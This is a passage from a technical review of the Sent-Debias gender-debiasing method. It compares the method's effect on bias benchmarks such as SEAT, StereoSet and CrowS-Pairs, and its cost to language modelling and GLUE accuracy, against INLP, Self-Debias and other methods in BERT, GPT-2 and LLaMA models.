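Ten of the twelve test scores ended closer to neutral. The exceptions are ALBERT on CrowS-Pairs and GPT-2 on SEAT. The composite fell in all four models, but the effect differed widely between tests. On StereoSet, Sent-Debias removed about half of GPT-2's distance from 50 and only 9% of BERT's. On CrowS-Pairs, it removed 11% of GPT-2's and 68% of BERT's.

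The six separate SEAT tests give a better idea of how consistent the method is:

| Model | Tests closer to zero | Significant effects before | Significant effects after |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 4 of 6 | 4 | 2 |
| ALBERT | 6 of 6 | 5 | 3 |
| RoBERTa | 6 of 6 | 5 | 5 |
| GPT-2 | 1 of 6 | 0 | 0 |

ALBERT has the clearest improvement. RoBERTa's scores all moved in the right direction, but by so little that every significant effect remained significant. Sent-Debias barely weakened the link between men and maths and science in RoBERTa's sentence vectors. The score for associating male names with maths, for example, went from 1.460 to 1.372.

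Both of BERT's failures are on tests with gendered terms such as "man" and "woman". The link between gendered terms and careers went from +0.090 to −0.298, and the link with maths from −0.124 to −0.626. Negative scores mean the female terms lie closer to careers or maths. Liang and colleagues had found the same reversal on careers, from +0.108 to −0.437, using a different word list, different texts and a different kind of sentence vector. The reversal is therefore unlikely to be specific to one implementation, and more probably comes from an association already in BERT's vectors.

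The results for names are more encouraging. Meade and colleagues estimated the gender direction from 57 word pairs that contain no personal names, so any effect on names must generalize beyond those words. On the three SEAT tests that use names, the average bias score fell from 0.909 to 0.423 for BERT, from 0.805 to 0.542 for ALBERT and from 1.214 to 1.122 for RoBERTa. In these models at least, the direction that separates "he" from "she" overlaps with the one that separates "John" from "Amy", though the effect in RoBERTa is slight.

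### Why CrowS-Pairs fell further than StereoSet

BERT and RoBERTa both improved far more on CrowS-Pairs than on StereoSet. On CrowS-Pairs, BERT's fall is a net change of 13 pairs out of 262, and RoBERTa's is 21. On StereoSet, BERT's fall is about seven items out of roughly 770, which could easily be chance unless nearly all the changed answers went the same way.

A gap like this could mean the subtraction made male words more likely in general, which would affect Meade and colleagues' CrowS-Pairs scores more than their StereoSet scores. Suppose the stereotyped sentence contains the female word in 85% of the gender pairs, and a general shift towards male words changes which sentence the model prefers in a tenth of those pairs and a tenth of the rest. About 22 pairs would move away from the stereotype and about 4 towards it, so the score would fall by 7 points. That is more than BERT's actual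 fall and nearly as much as RoBERTa's, and it would happen without any particular stereotype becoming weaker.

Researchers could check this by splitting the pairs into those where the stereotyped sentence has the female word and those where it has the male word. If stereotypes have weakened, the bias scores for both groups should move towards 50. If male words have simply become more likely, the score will fall in the first group and rise in the second. The published totals combine the two groups, so it is hard to know how much of the improvement on CrowS-Pairs reflects weaker stereotypes.

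### ALBERT and GPT-2

ALBERT's CrowS-Pairs score was 48.09 before debiasing, and Sent-Debias moved it slightly further below 50. The composite still falls by 1.2 points, but the average distance from 50 falls by only 0.4, from 5.9 to 5.5. The CrowS-Pairs change amounts to two pairs, and the starting score is within the range expected from random choices, so this test had no clear bias to remove. The evidence that Sent-Debias reduces bias in ALBERT comes mainly from SEAT.

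GPT-2 has a similar problem on SEAT. Its average before debiasing was 0.113, already below the roughly 0.14 expected from random scatter alone, so it had little room to improve. After debiasing, its scores on the two science tests moved in opposite directions. On the test with gendered terms, the score rose from −0.224 to +0.306, so male terms became more closely linked to science. On the test with names, it fell from −0.287 to −0.667, so female names became more closely linked to science. If the method had added a stereotype about men and science, both scores should have risen. Neither effect is statistically significant, though SEAT's test is one-sided and could not show −0.667 to be significant with any sample size.

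Like Sent-Debias, counterfactual data augmentation (CDA) raised GPT-2's SEAT average, in its case to 0.480. CDA trains the model further on Wikipedia text with the gendered words swapped. INLP left the average almost unchanged at 0.119.

GPT-2's StereoSet score fell by 6.6 points, an apparent improvement of about 50 items. But GPT-2 also lost far more of its language modelling ability than the other three models did, which can itself pull the score towards 50. Random errors from this loss probably don't explain the whole fall. If they had halved GPT-2's distance from 50 on StereoSet, they should also have brought its CrowS-Pairs score down to about 53, but that score fell by only two pairs, to 56.11. The subtraction may have changed something more specific to StereoSet's items, but the totals don't show whether that was stereotyping.

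### Sent-Debias against other methods

Meade and colleagues concluded that Self-Debias, which is unrelated to Sent-Debias despite the similar name, was the strongest of the five methods they tested. It adds a sentence before the model's input stating that discriminatory text follows, checks which words become more likely, and lowers the probability of those words in the model's normal output. It doesn't change any vectors, so SEAT can't measure its effect.

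For gender alone, their figures don't support that ranking:

| Model | StereoSet: Sent-Debias | StereoSet: INLP | StereoSet: Self-Debias | CrowS-Pairs: Sent-Debias | CrowS-Pairs: INLP | CrowS-Pairs: Self-Debias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 59.37 | 57.25 | 59.34 | 52.29 | 51.15 | 52.29 |
| ALBERT | 58.38 | 58.05 | 61.52 | 47.33 | 47.33 | 45.04 |
| RoBERTa | 62.77 | 60.82 | 65.04 | 52.11 | 55.17 | 57.09 |
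| GPT-2 | 56.05 | 60.17 | 60.84 | 56.11 | 53.44 | 56.11 |

Sent-Debias's bias scores ended closer to 50 than Self-Debias's in five of the eight comparisons and tied in two. In the eighth, BERT on StereoSet, its score was 0.03 points further from 50. Self-Debias moved both of ALBERT's scores further from 50. It ranks highly overall because it was more reliable on race and religion and did less damage to language modelling in GPT-2.

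INLP had a lower SEAT average than Sent-Debias in all four models and a lower StereoSet score in three. This is expected, because INLP removes much more from the representations. Meade and colleagues ran it for 80 rounds on each BERT-style model but only ten on GPT-2, because more rounds made the results unstable.

In *An Empirical Analysis of Parameter-Efficient Methods for Debiasing Pre-Trained Language Models*, Xie and Lukasiewicz (2023) compared Sent-Debias with several methods that retrain part of the model on Wikipedia text with gender words swapped. The best was adapter tuning, which inserts small new modules between a model's existing parts and trains only those modules. For BERT, they contain about 304,000 parameters, less than 0.3% of the model's total. BERT with adapters scored 56.04 on StereoSet and 51.68 on CrowS-Pairs, compared with 59.37 and 52.29 for Sent-Debias. The StereoSet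 difference is clear, but the CrowS-Pairs difference amounts to fewer than two sentence pairs.

Sent-Debias did better against two lighter methods, which train a few extra vectors to steer the model. On BERT, these methods beat it on StereoSet but did worse on CrowS-Pairs, and on GPT-2 the results were reversed. There, both lighter methods scored about 61.3 on StereoSet and between 54 and 55 on CrowS-Pairs, while Meade and colleagues report 56.05 and 56.11 for Sent-Debias. No method in this comparison led on both tests for both models, which is another reason not to rely on one test.

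Xie and Lukasiewicz's scores for Sent-Debias on BERT match Meade and colleagues' to the second decimal place. Xie and Lukasiewicz followed the same evaluation procedure, so the match confirms that the figures are reproducible but adds no independent evidence about the method. They ran each training method with five random seeds, and the CrowS-Pairs scores for retraining all of BERT had a standard deviation of 2.15 points. Sent-Debias involves no training, so rerunning it on the same sentences should give the same result, but a different sample of Wikipedia sentences could give a different direction. Both papers report a single Sent-Debias score for each model, so readers can't tell how much the choice of sentences affects the score.

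### Seven models, including LLaMA

In *GRADIEND*, Drechsel and Herbold (2025) extended the comparison to seven models: two sizes of BERT, DistilBERT (a compressed version of BERT), RoBERTa, GPT-2 and two 3-billion-parameter versions of LLaMA-3.2, one of which had extra training to follow instructions. Their own method, also called GRADIEND, alters a model's treatment of gender by using its training gradients to learn which weights to change.

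For each model, they ranked every method by its StereoSet score and again by its SEAT average. They rescaled the ranks so that 1 is the best and 0 the worst, then averaged them over the models. These are the results for gender when they used each method on its own:

| Method | StereoSet rank | SEAT rank | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| Sent-Debias | 0.48 | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| GRADIEND | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.46 |
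| CDA (without LLaMA) | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.44 |
| Self-Debias | 0.41 | not applicable | 0.41 |
| LEACE | 0.32 | 0.41 | 0.36 |
| RLACE | 0.21 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| No debiasing | 0.11 | 0.23 | 0.17 |

Sent-Debias came second among the single methods and tied for first on SEAT. Combinations of methods did better. GRADIEND followed by INLP had the highest mean rank, 0.88. GRADIEND followed by Sent-Debias reached 0.64, only slightly above Sent-Debias alone, because its StereoSet rank rose to 0.67 while its SEAT rank fell to 0.61.

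LEACE's low ranking is surprising at first, because it is newer than Sent-Debias and, unlike Sent-Debias, comes with a mathematical guarantee that no linear classifier can recover the removed information. But Sent-Debias sets the gender component to zero, which may also displace every vector, and LEACE avoids this. The displacement affects both the cosine similarities in SEAT and the word probabilities in StereoSet, so part of Sent-Debias's lead could come from moving the vectors rather than from removing more gender information. The two methods also differ in other ways, so the rankings alone can't confirm this explanation.

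Ranks also don't show the size of an improvement. A method that lowered every score by a tenth of a point would rank above one that had no effect, and far above it if several other methods fell in between. Drechsel and Herbold used ranks because the scores were so uncertain. For BERT-base before debiasing, the 95% confidence intervals they calculated by resampling the test items were 61.24 ± 1.89 on StereoSet and 0.61 ± 0.29 on SEAT. They conclude that existing methods look less clearly effective than earlier research suggested.

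They count an improvement as significant only if the intervals before and after debiasing don't overlap, so a StereoSet score would have to fall by almost four points. Of the four falls that Meade and colleagues reported, only GPT-2's is that large. A test on the changes in individual items would detect smaller improvements, so a method that fails this stricter test may still have had an effect.

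The LLaMA models matter most for judging whether Sent-Debias works beyond the BERT era, since they are nearly thirty times the size of BERT-base and date from 2024. An average over seven models shows little about how well the method works on these two, because a StereoSet rank of 0.48 could come from middling results on all seven, or from good results on the five older models and bad ones on both LLaMA models. Even good results on the LLaMA models would be weak evidence about today's leading models, which are far larger.

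The study isn't fully independent of the earlier one either. Drechsel and Herbold ran Sent-Debias with Meade and colleagues' code, and the starting scores for GPT-2 are the same in both studies. Any mistake in how that code estimates the gender direction would affect both.

### Race and religion

Sent-Debias was much less reliable on other types of bias. In Meade and colleagues' race experiments, six of the twelve scores moved closer to neutral and the other six, including the StereoSet scores of BERT, ALBERT and RoBERTa, moved further away. One reason may be that the word list has only six sets of terms, some of them place names such as Africa, America and China, so the resulting directions could reflect geography as much as race. For religion, StereoSet scores fell in all four models, but some CrowS-Pairs scores went far past neutral. ALBERT's dropped from 60.00 to 25.71, a net switch of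 36 of the 105 pairs, so the model now gave the less stereotyped sentence a higher probability in nearly three quarters of them. This looks more like a general change in the probabilities of words for different religions than a loss of stereotypes. Sent-Debias did better in Drechsel and Herbold's ranks, with 0.55 for race and 0.64 for religion, against 0.44 and 0.33 for unaltered models. However, none of the methods they tested produced a statistically significant improvement on SEAT for either race or religion.

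### A table that confuses Sent-Debias with Self-Debias

Later papers often copy earlier results into their own comparison tables, and at least one of them has mixed up the two similarly named methods. Parihar, Parde and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models*, introduce a version of CDA in which a larger language model rewrites the swapped sentences with more context. Their table of results lists scores for Sent-Debias and Self-Debias that match Meade and colleagues' numbers, but some are in the wrong row. Each cell here gives the StereoSet stereotype score, followed by the language modelling score:

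| Model and method | Meade and colleagues | Parihar and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, Sent-Debias | 56.05, 87.43 | 60.84, 89.07 |
| GPT-2, Self-Debias | 60.84, 89.07 | 56.05, 87.43 |
| BERT, Sent-Debias | 59.37, 84.20 | 59.37, 84.09 |
| BERT, Self-Debias | 59.34, 84.09 | 59.34, 84.20 |

Both scores are swapped between the two methods for GPT-2, but only the language modelling scores are swapped for BERT. The slip is easy to make because the methods are in neighbouring rows of Meade and colleagues' tables, and hard to spot because the methods have identical CrowS-Pairs scores on both models. Xie and Lukasiewicz match the BERT scores to the right methods.

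The error for BERT is trivial. For GPT-2, it makes Sent-Debias appear to lower the stereotype score by 1.8 points instead of 6.6, and makes Self-Debias appear to have the best stereotype score in the table. With the correct labels, Sent-Debias would be level with Parihar and colleagues' own method, which scored 56.13.

The same row contains an arithmetic mistake. Parihar and colleagues report an icat score, which combines the other two scores, of 73.18 for Sent-Debias. A stereotype score of 56.05 and a language modelling score of 87.43 give an icat of 76.85, which would have been the highest in the table for GPT-2.

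The table also combines results from different experiments. Parihar and colleagues list a CrowS-Pairs score of 51.52 for GPT-2 without debiasing, whereas Meade and colleagues measured 56.87. In Meade and colleagues' experiment, Sent-Debias lowered the score by less than one point, to 56.11. The table copies that 56.11 but compares it with 51.52, which makes it look as though Sent-Debias increased GPT-2's bias by almost five points.

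## How much language modelling ability and task accuracy does it cost?

How much performance a model loses after Sent-Debias depends on how people use it. When the model predicts words without further training, BERT does almost as well as before, but GPT-2 does much worse. When developers fine-tune the model on a task, accuracy usually changes by less than a point, and some of the apparent loss comes from a single test with 71 questions. The main exception is BERT's accuracy on film reviews, which fell by 3.6 points in the original experiments.

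### Predicting words

Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts a text. At each position the model gives every possible token a probability, and perplexity summarises the probabilities of the tokens that were really there. For a text of $N$ tokens, it is

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log P(t_i \mid t_1, \dots, t_{i-1})\right)$$

Lower is better. A model with a perplexity of 30 is as uncertain, on average, as someone guessing among 30 equally likely tokens.

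BERT predicts a missing word from the words on both sides of it, so the standard perplexity formula doesn't fit it. Meade and colleagues instead used pseudo-perplexity, which hides each token in turn and has the model predict it from all the others. That is an easier task, so BERT's figures look far better than GPT-2's and can't be compared with them. Both sets of figures come from 10% of WikiText-2.

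The table also gives each model's language modelling score from StereoSet. "Dropout" means further training with more of the network's internal signals randomly switched off.

| Method | BERT perplexity | BERT language modelling score | GPT-2 perplexity | GPT-2 language modelling score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No debiasing | 4.469 | 84.17 | 30.158 | 91.01 |
| Sent-Debias | 4.483 | 84.20 | 65.493 | 87.43 |
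| INLP | 6.152 | 80.63 | 42.534 | 91.62 |
| Self-Debias | 5.494 | 84.09 | 31.909 | 89.07 |
| CDA | 4.096 | 83.08 | 35.343 | 90.36 |
| Dropout | 4.202 | 83.04 | 37.370 | 90.40 |

Sent-Debias raised BERT's perplexity by 0.3%, the smallest change of any method, and GPT-2's by 117%, the largest. The typical probability GPT-2 gave to the correct token therefore fell from 3.3% to 1.5%. CDA and dropout lowered BERT's perplexity, and Meade and colleagues suspect this is because both methods trained the model further on Wikipedia, the source of the test text.

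The other two models' language modelling scores hardly changed. ALBERT's fell from 89.77 to 88.98 and RoBERTa's rose from 88.93 to 88.94. GPT-2 is therefore the only one of the four models whose score clearly fell.

### How much should forgetting gender cost?

Removing gender information unavoidably makes a model somewhat worse at predicting text, because gender helps to predict words like "he" and "she". A simple example gives a rough upper limit on the increase in loss for such a word. Suppose that a model correctly gives "she" a probability of 1 based on the context, and that debiasing leaves it unable to choose between "she" and "he". It then gives each word a probability of 1/2, so the loss on that word rises by $\log 2$, or about 0.69.

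In the text that Trhlik and colleagues assembled to imitate BERT's training data, male and female terms together made up 3.1% of the words. At that rate, the average loss over all words would rise by about 0.02, raising GPT-2's perplexity from 30.2 to 30.8 and BERT's pseudo-perplexity from 4.47 to 4.57.

BERT stayed below this limit, as would be expected if the subtraction removed only a little gender information or if BERT made little use of the direction in its predictions. GPT-2 far exceeded the limit. Halving the probability of every word in the text would have doubled its perplexity to 60.3, but it actually rose to 65.5. Most of the damage must therefore affect words that have nothing to do with gender.

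The estimated direction may capture much more than gender, or setting the component along it to zero may shift every vector. BERT's extra normalization step may reduce this shift, but INLP still raised BERT's pseudo-perplexity by 38%.

Meade and colleagues also removed race and religion subspaces from GPT-2. Its language modelling score rose slightly, to 91.38, when they removed the race subspace, and fell only to 90.53 when they removed the religion subspace. Subtracting a direction from GPT-2's final hidden states is therefore not harmful in itself, and something about the gender direction made it worse. They published perplexities only for gender, so the other two subtractions may have done damage that the language modelling score doesn't show.

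A simple way to distinguish between the two explanations would be to subtract only each vector's deviation from the average along the gender direction, then measure perplexity again. If perplexity drops back to about 31, the displacement caused most of the damage, and developers could avoid it without a tradeoff. If it stays near 65, the direction itself carries information that GPT-2 needs.

### Did GPT-2 score better on bias because it got worse?

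GPT-2's stereotype score on StereoSet fell from 62.65 to 56.05 after Sent-Debias. Since random answers pull the score towards 50, part of that improvement could come from damage to the model's language modelling ability.

Worse language modelling could explain part of the 6.6-point fall in the stereotype score. We can estimate that part by assuming that the debiased model answers some StereoSet items at random and the rest as before. The fall in its language modelling score from 91.01 to 87.43 would then imply random answers on about 9% of the items. This would lower the stereotype score to about 61.5, a fall of only 1.1 points.

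We can check this estimate against the results for ALBERT, where CDA and dropout each cut the language modelling score by nearly 13 points, to about 77. The same reasoning gives a stereotype score of about 56.8 in both cases, and the actual scores were 55.85 and 58.40. The estimate is off by one or two points for ALBERT, but by more than five for GPT-2 with Sent-Debias. This suggests that the subtraction did more to GPT-2's answers than add random errors.

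However, the estimate could be too low. Rejecting "fish" in a sentence about girls is easy, but the choice between "soft" and "determined" is often close, so a disturbance that rarely changes the easy answers could change many of the close ones. If the model's margins follow a bell curve and vary about three times as widely in the easy comparisons as in the close ones, the same random disturbance would produce both of GPT-2's falls. Publishing the margins for each item would settle this. The nearly unchanged CrowS-Pairs score is only weak evidence against such a disturbance.

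The language modelling score can also understate damage. INLP raised GPT-2's perplexity by 41%, yet the model's score went up. Meade and colleagues calculated the score from all of StereoSet's test items, including those on race, religion and professions, so it doesn't show whether a model lost more ability on sentences about men and women than on the rest.

GPT-2's icat, which combines the language modelling and stereotype scores, rises from 68.0 to 76.9 after Sent-Debias, even though the model's perplexity more than doubles. A developer who used icat to choose a debiasing method for generating text with GPT-2 would pick the one that most harmed the model's predictions.

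### Grammar and world knowledge

Trhlik and colleagues looked for damage with a composite performance score that covers grammar and world knowledge. Like perplexity, this score is measured with the model's weights frozen, so it gives little information about accuracy after fine-tuning. They left out SuperGLUE, a set of language understanding tasks that would have measured this, because each run took two to three hours on their hardware.

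Trhlik and colleagues found that the effect of Sent-Debias on this score varied across their three models, but they show its size only in a chart. They conclude that methods applied after training are especially sensitive to a model's design and to how it was trained.

Their results for INLP suggest why. Removing gender information with INLP improved the performance of the heavily trained LTG-BERT, hurt the lightly trained LTG-Baseline and did not seriously harm BERT. Trhlik and colleagues think that LTG-BERT had overfitted (learned its training text too closely) and that deleting some information made it generalise better. If so, a stable or better score after debiasing doesn't prove that the deleted information was useless, because the benefit of less overfitting could have offset the harm from deleting it.

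An average over several models can also hide a large drop in one of them. Drechsel and Herbold found that Sent-Debias lowered the StereoSet language modelling score by an average of 0.52 points across seven models, from 87.46 to 86.94. If GPT-2, one of the seven, lost 3.6 points here too, that alone would account for 0.51 points of the average drop, and the other six would show almost no net change.

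### Task accuracy in the first experiments

Liang and colleagues tested accuracy by training classifiers on debiased vectors:

| Task | BERT before | BERT after | ELMo before | ELMo after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 92.7 | 89.1 | 89.6 | 90.0 |
| CoLA (grammar) | 57.6 | 55.4 | 39.1 | 37.1 |
| QNLI (question answering) | 91.3 | 90.6 | not tested | not tested |

The SST-2 and QNLI figures are percentages of correct answers. Researchers usually score CoLA by Matthews correlation, where 100 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance, so BERT's 57.6 does not mean it judged 57.6% of the sentences correctly.

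Debiasing lowered BERT's accuracy on SST-2 by 3.6 points. Its error rate rose from 7.3% to 10.9%, which is about 50% more mistakes. Liang and colleagues describe the losses as "1 - 3%", and in a table caption they make the stronger claim that performance "is not hurt by the debiasing step".

Some of the accuracy changes are small enough to be due to chance. Drechsel and Herbold report that the standard validation sets have 872 sentences for SST-2 and 5,463 questions for QNLI. If Liang and colleagues used these sets, BERT's loss on SST-2 was about 31 sentences, too many to be explained by the choice of test sentences. ELMo's gain was only three or four sentences and could easily be due to chance. The 0.7-point loss on QNLI could also be due to chance.

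Variation between training runs is harder to rule out as a cause of the drop in SST-2 accuracy, because Liang and colleagues give a single score for each model. Without repeated runs, nobody can tell how much of the drop comes from subtracting the gender subspace.

Liang and colleagues offer a separate explanation for each of the two tasks with the largest losses. They point out that CoLA depends on fine grammatical detail, including whether pronouns match the rest of the sentence. Detecting the error in "The woman hurt himself", for example, requires information about gender. Both models lost about the same amount on CoLA, which fits this explanation.

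The paper attributes BERT's lower accuracy on SST-2 to a correlation between gender and the labels in sentiment datasets. A classifier can gain accuracy by using gender as a clue, and loses it when debiasing removes the clue. If so, some of the lost accuracy would be a sign that debiasing had worked. But the ELMo classifier learned from the same labels and didn't lose any accuracy. ELMo's gender direction may have been a poor one, since its bias scores hardly changed either. A more direct test would be to check whether BERT's new errors were mostly in reviews that mention men or women.

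The SST-2 result also makes it more likely that the original program subtracts the average of each pair before PCA, rather than centring male and female sentences separately as in the printed formula. Once BERT has learned to judge film reviews, its sentence representations should differ mostly in whether the review is favourable. With separate centring, PCA would probably return the direction that encodes this difference, and subtracting it should lower accuracy by far more than 3.6 points. This reasoning assumes that BERT had finished fine-tuning before the subtraction. If its weights were still changing, it could have learned to encode the information in other directions.

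### GLUE scores and a test with 71 questions

Meade and colleagues fine-tuned each debiased model on the nine tasks in GLUE. They trained for three epochs and averaged the results of three runs, which makes their figures more dependable than single scores. The last two columns leave out WNLI, the smallest task:

| Model | GLUE before | GLUE after | Change | Change without WNLI | Average without WNLI |
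|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 77.74 | 77.81 | +0.07 | +0.02 | 82.0 → 82.0 |
| ALBERT | 79.10 | 78.46 | −0.64 | −0.31 | 83.6 → 83.3 |
| RoBERTa | 81.28 | 81.40 | +0.12 | +0.14 | 84.4 → 84.5 |
| GPT-2 | 73.01 | 72.63 | −0.38 | +0.16 | 76.7 → 76.9 |

In WNLI, a model judges whether a sentence still holds after a pronoun has been replaced with the person or thing it might refer to. The task has only 71 validation questions, but it counts as much towards the GLUE average as QQP, which has 40,430. GPT-2's WNLI score fell from 43.19 to 38.50. Over three runs, it got 82 of 213 answers right instead of 92. The ten additional wrong answers lowered its GLUE average by 0.52 points, more than the whole reported loss.

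The WNLI scores are also too poor to be informative. Each question has two possible answers, and three of the four models did worse than random guessing, both before and after debiasing. RoBERTa scored 56.34% (40 of 71) with and without Sent-Debias, probably because it gave the same answer to every question. Devlin and colleagues left WNLI out of their GLUE results for BERT because of problems with how the dataset was built.

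WNLI also distorts the results for other debiasing methods. With INLP, BERT's GLUE average falls by 0.99 points, but this is due to a 10.8-point drop on WNLI. Without that task, the average rises by 0.24 points. GLUE averages are therefore a better way to compare debiasing methods when they exclude WNLI.

ALBERT still shows a loss when WNLI is excluded. It lost 1.71 points on CoLA and 1.32 on RTE. RTE is also a small task, with 277 validation examples, so the loss there amounts to fewer than four examples per run. Drechsel and Herbold's margins of error for the models they tested ranged from 3.2 to 6.3 points on RTE and reached 6.3 on CoLA. ALBERT's losses are well within such margins, so they are weak evidence of harm.

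Serious damage to a model can show up in its GLUE scores. Dropout cut ALBERT's CoLA score from 55.51 to 12.37 and its GLUE average by 5.66 points. None of the Sent-Debias results shows a drop nearly as large.

GPT-2's GLUE result is the most surprising, because its perplexity had more than doubled. Similarly, ALBERT with CDA lost 12.7 points on its language modelling score but only 1.0 on GLUE. Fine-tuning seems to repair much of the damage, either because the model relearns what it needs or because the new classifier adjusts to the shifted vectors. A small loss on GLUE is therefore no reason to expect a small loss when the model generates text.

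### Why the two sets of results disagree

Both papers report BERT's scores on the same three tasks:

| Task | Liang and colleagues | Meade and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 92.7 → 89.1 | 92.6 → 92.3 |
| CoLA | 57.6 → 55.4 | 55.9 → 56.4 |
| QNLI | 91.3 → 90.6 | 91.4 → 91.5 |

The starting scores are close, so the difference comes from the scores after debiasing. The losses in the first column are 3.6, 2.2 and 0.7 points. The only loss in the second column is 0.3 points on SST-2.

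The order of the steps is one possible reason. In Liang and colleagues' procedure, only a linear classifier can adapt to the loss of the gender direction, whereas in Meade and colleagues' experiments the whole model could learn to do the task without that direction.

The two papers also removed different directions. Liang and colleagues estimated theirs from the vector their classifier used. Meade and colleagues estimated theirs from an average over tokens. If their classifiers used BERT's special marker, as is usual, the direction may have mattered less to the task.

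A third possibility is that the 2020 losses are partly noise. If BERT was still training while the subtraction was applied, as the published commands suggest, the difference between one run and an average of three becomes a more likely explanation. Running both procedures several times on the same tasks would show how much each explanation contributes.

It is safer for a developer to keep the subtraction on while fine-tuning the whole model, since this set-up has the smallest reported losses in accuracy. But the model could also relearn gender information along another direction during fine-tuning, so higher accuracy may come with less debiasing.

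### Seven models on GLUE and SuperGLUE

Drechsel and Herbold repeated the GLUE tests on their seven models and added SuperGLUE, a harder successor with eight tasks. On average, Sent-Debias lowered the GLUE score by 0.44 points, from 68.70 to 68.27, and the SuperGLUE score by 0.08, from 52.37 to 52.29.

For a single model, the 95% margins of error ranged from 1.0 to 2.0 points on GLUE and from 1.2 to 2.4 on SuperGLUE. An average over seven models is more precise than one model's score, but a change of 0.44 is still small compared with these margins. Results for related methods also look noisy. INLP raised the GLUE average by 0.13 and lowered the SuperGLUE average by 0.82, while LEACE raised GLUE by 0.01 and lowered SuperGLUE by 1.71.

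The averages also combine fine-tuned and zero-shot results. Drechsel and Herbold fine-tuned the five older models on each task, but tested the two LLaMA models zero-shot, without any training on it. A zero-shot model can't adapt to the subtraction, so its results are more comparable to perplexity than to accuracy after fine-tuning. If the five older models lost nothing on GLUE, the average of −0.44 would mean that the LLaMA models lost about 1.5 points each. If all seven lost about the same amount, the LLaMA models would have lost much less than GPT-2's perplexity might suggest.

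People mostly use recent models without fine-tuning them. The relevant evidence for this use comes from word prediction and zero-shot tasks, and there is much less of it than there is for fine-tuned BERT-style models.

### Losses that an average can hide

These benchmarks all average over many examples, most of which may not depend on gender. If a benchmark has few sentences that are actually about men or women, a method can reduce accuracy on those sentences while barely changing the average score.

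Suppose the right answer depends on someone's gender in 5% of a task's examples, and debiasing lowers accuracy on those examples by 40 points. Accuracy on the whole task falls by 2 points. Since GLUE averages nine tasks, the overall score falls by only 0.22, far less than the margin of error for one model. A user whose texts are mostly about particular men and women would still notice the drop in accuracy.

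How much this matters depends on how common such examples are. Gendered words are common. When Trhlik and colleagues added a gender-swapped copy of every sentence with a gendered term to their training text, the text grew by about 59%. If benchmarks resemble that text, a loss on every sentence with a gendered word would clearly lower the average score. But a model doesn't need gender information to get many of these sentences right. A review that calls an actor's performance dull is negative whether the actor is a man or a woman. The examples most at risk are those in which gender decides the answer, and they are probably much rarer.

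There is some evidence that the hidden losses are small for BERT. On StereoSet's gender items alone, Kansal and colleagues' version of Sent-Debias had almost the same language modelling score as the original model. But that test rarely requires knowing anyone's gender, and the direction they removed may have missed much of the gender difference.

A better test would report accuracy separately for examples that mention men, women, and neither, because an average over the whole benchmark can understate the harm from debiasing. It would also have to separate legitimate uses of gender from stereotyped ones. A model has lost something useful if it no longer connects "herself" with "the woman". But if most of the nurses in the test are women, a model may also score lower because it no longer assumes that a nurse is a woman, which is what the developer wanted. Counting both as lost accuracy would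 overstate the harm.

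## Is the gender information gone, and are decisions fairer?

The answer to both questions is mostly no. After Sent-Debias, a simple classifier can still separate stereotypically female words such as "nurse" from stereotypically male ones such as "engineer" almost as well as before. When researchers used debiased models to predict people's occupations, the predictions depended much less on words like "he" and "she", but the gap between how often the models were right about women and about men in the same job hardly changed. The gap can remain because a text about a woman usually differs from a text about a man in more than its pronouns.

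### Gender in debiased word vectors

In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg tested two kinds of debiased word vectors, Hard-Debias and GN-GloVe. GN-GloVe's training procedure pushes gender into a single number in each vector, which the user then drops. They excluded words that are gendered by definition, such as "mother", and labelled the rest male or female by their position before debiasing along the direction from "she" to "he", so the labels record each word's stereotype.

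They tried to recover these labels from the debiased vectors in two ways. A clustering algorithm sorted the 1,000 most biased words into two groups without seeing any labels, and a classifier learned from 1,000 biased words and then labelled 4,000 others. Random guessing would be right about half the time.

| Test | Hard-Debias: before | Hard-Debias: after | GN-GloVe: ordinary vectors | GN-GloVe: debiased |
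|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clustering | 99.9% | 92.5% | 100% | 85.6% |
| Classifier | 98.25% | 88.88% | 98.65% | 96.53% |

The reason is that removing one direction changes most similarities very little. For two vectors $x$ and $y$ and a gender direction $v$, the dot product after the subtraction is

$$\hat{x} \cdot \hat{y} = x \cdot y - (x \cdot v)(y \cdot v)$$

Words that were close for many reasons stay close after Hard-Debias. "Nurse" is no longer nearer to "she" than to "he", but it is still near "receptionist" and "caregiver". Across a list of professions, the correlation between a profession's original bias and its number of male-stereotyped neighbours fell from 0.75 to 0.61. Gonen and Goldberg consider these remaining links between stereotyped words more worrying than the link with "she", because a program that screens CVs could learn from some stereotyped words and generalise to others.

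The formula also holds for sentence vectors, so the argument applies to Sent-Debias too. The percentages may not, because Gonen and Goldberg chose the most biased words, which are the easiest to label, and used a nonlinear classifier. That classifier's success doesn't show that a linear one, like those people usually put on top of BERT, could do the same.

### Why a linear classifier can still find gender

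A linear classifier can use any difference between the average male vector and the average female vector. To prevent this, a method has to make the two averages equal. PCA instead finds the direction in which the paired vectors vary most, which can differ from the direction of the average difference.

Here is an example with two pairs of sentences and two-number vectors, after subtracting each pair's own average:

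| Sentence | Vector | After removing the top PCA direction |
|---|---|---|
| Pair A, male | (1, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Pair A, female | (−1, −1) | (0, −1) |
| Pair B, male | (2, −0.5) | (0, −0.5) |
| Pair B, female | (−2, 0.5) | (0, 0.5) |

PCA picks the first axis, which accounts for 80% of the variation. After the subtraction, the male sentences still average 0.25 on the second axis and the female ones −0.25. A classifier that labels sentences above 0.75 on that axis "male" and the rest "female" gets three of the four right.

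Using the average difference instead of the PCA direction would fix this for the paired sentences, but not for ordinary text. Real biographies of women and men differ in topic, since more of the women may be nurses and more of the men surgeons. Their average vectors then also differ along whatever direction separates nursing from surgery. The sentence pairs can't reveal that direction because swapping "he" for "she" doesn't change the topic.

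### Removing more directions with INLP

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, designed INLP to learn its directions from labelled data. If the first gender classifier has weights $w$, each vector $x$ becomes

$$x' = x - \frac{w \cdot x}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w$$

The user then trains a new classifier on the corrected vectors, removes its direction too, and repeats this until no classifier does better than always guessing the more common label.

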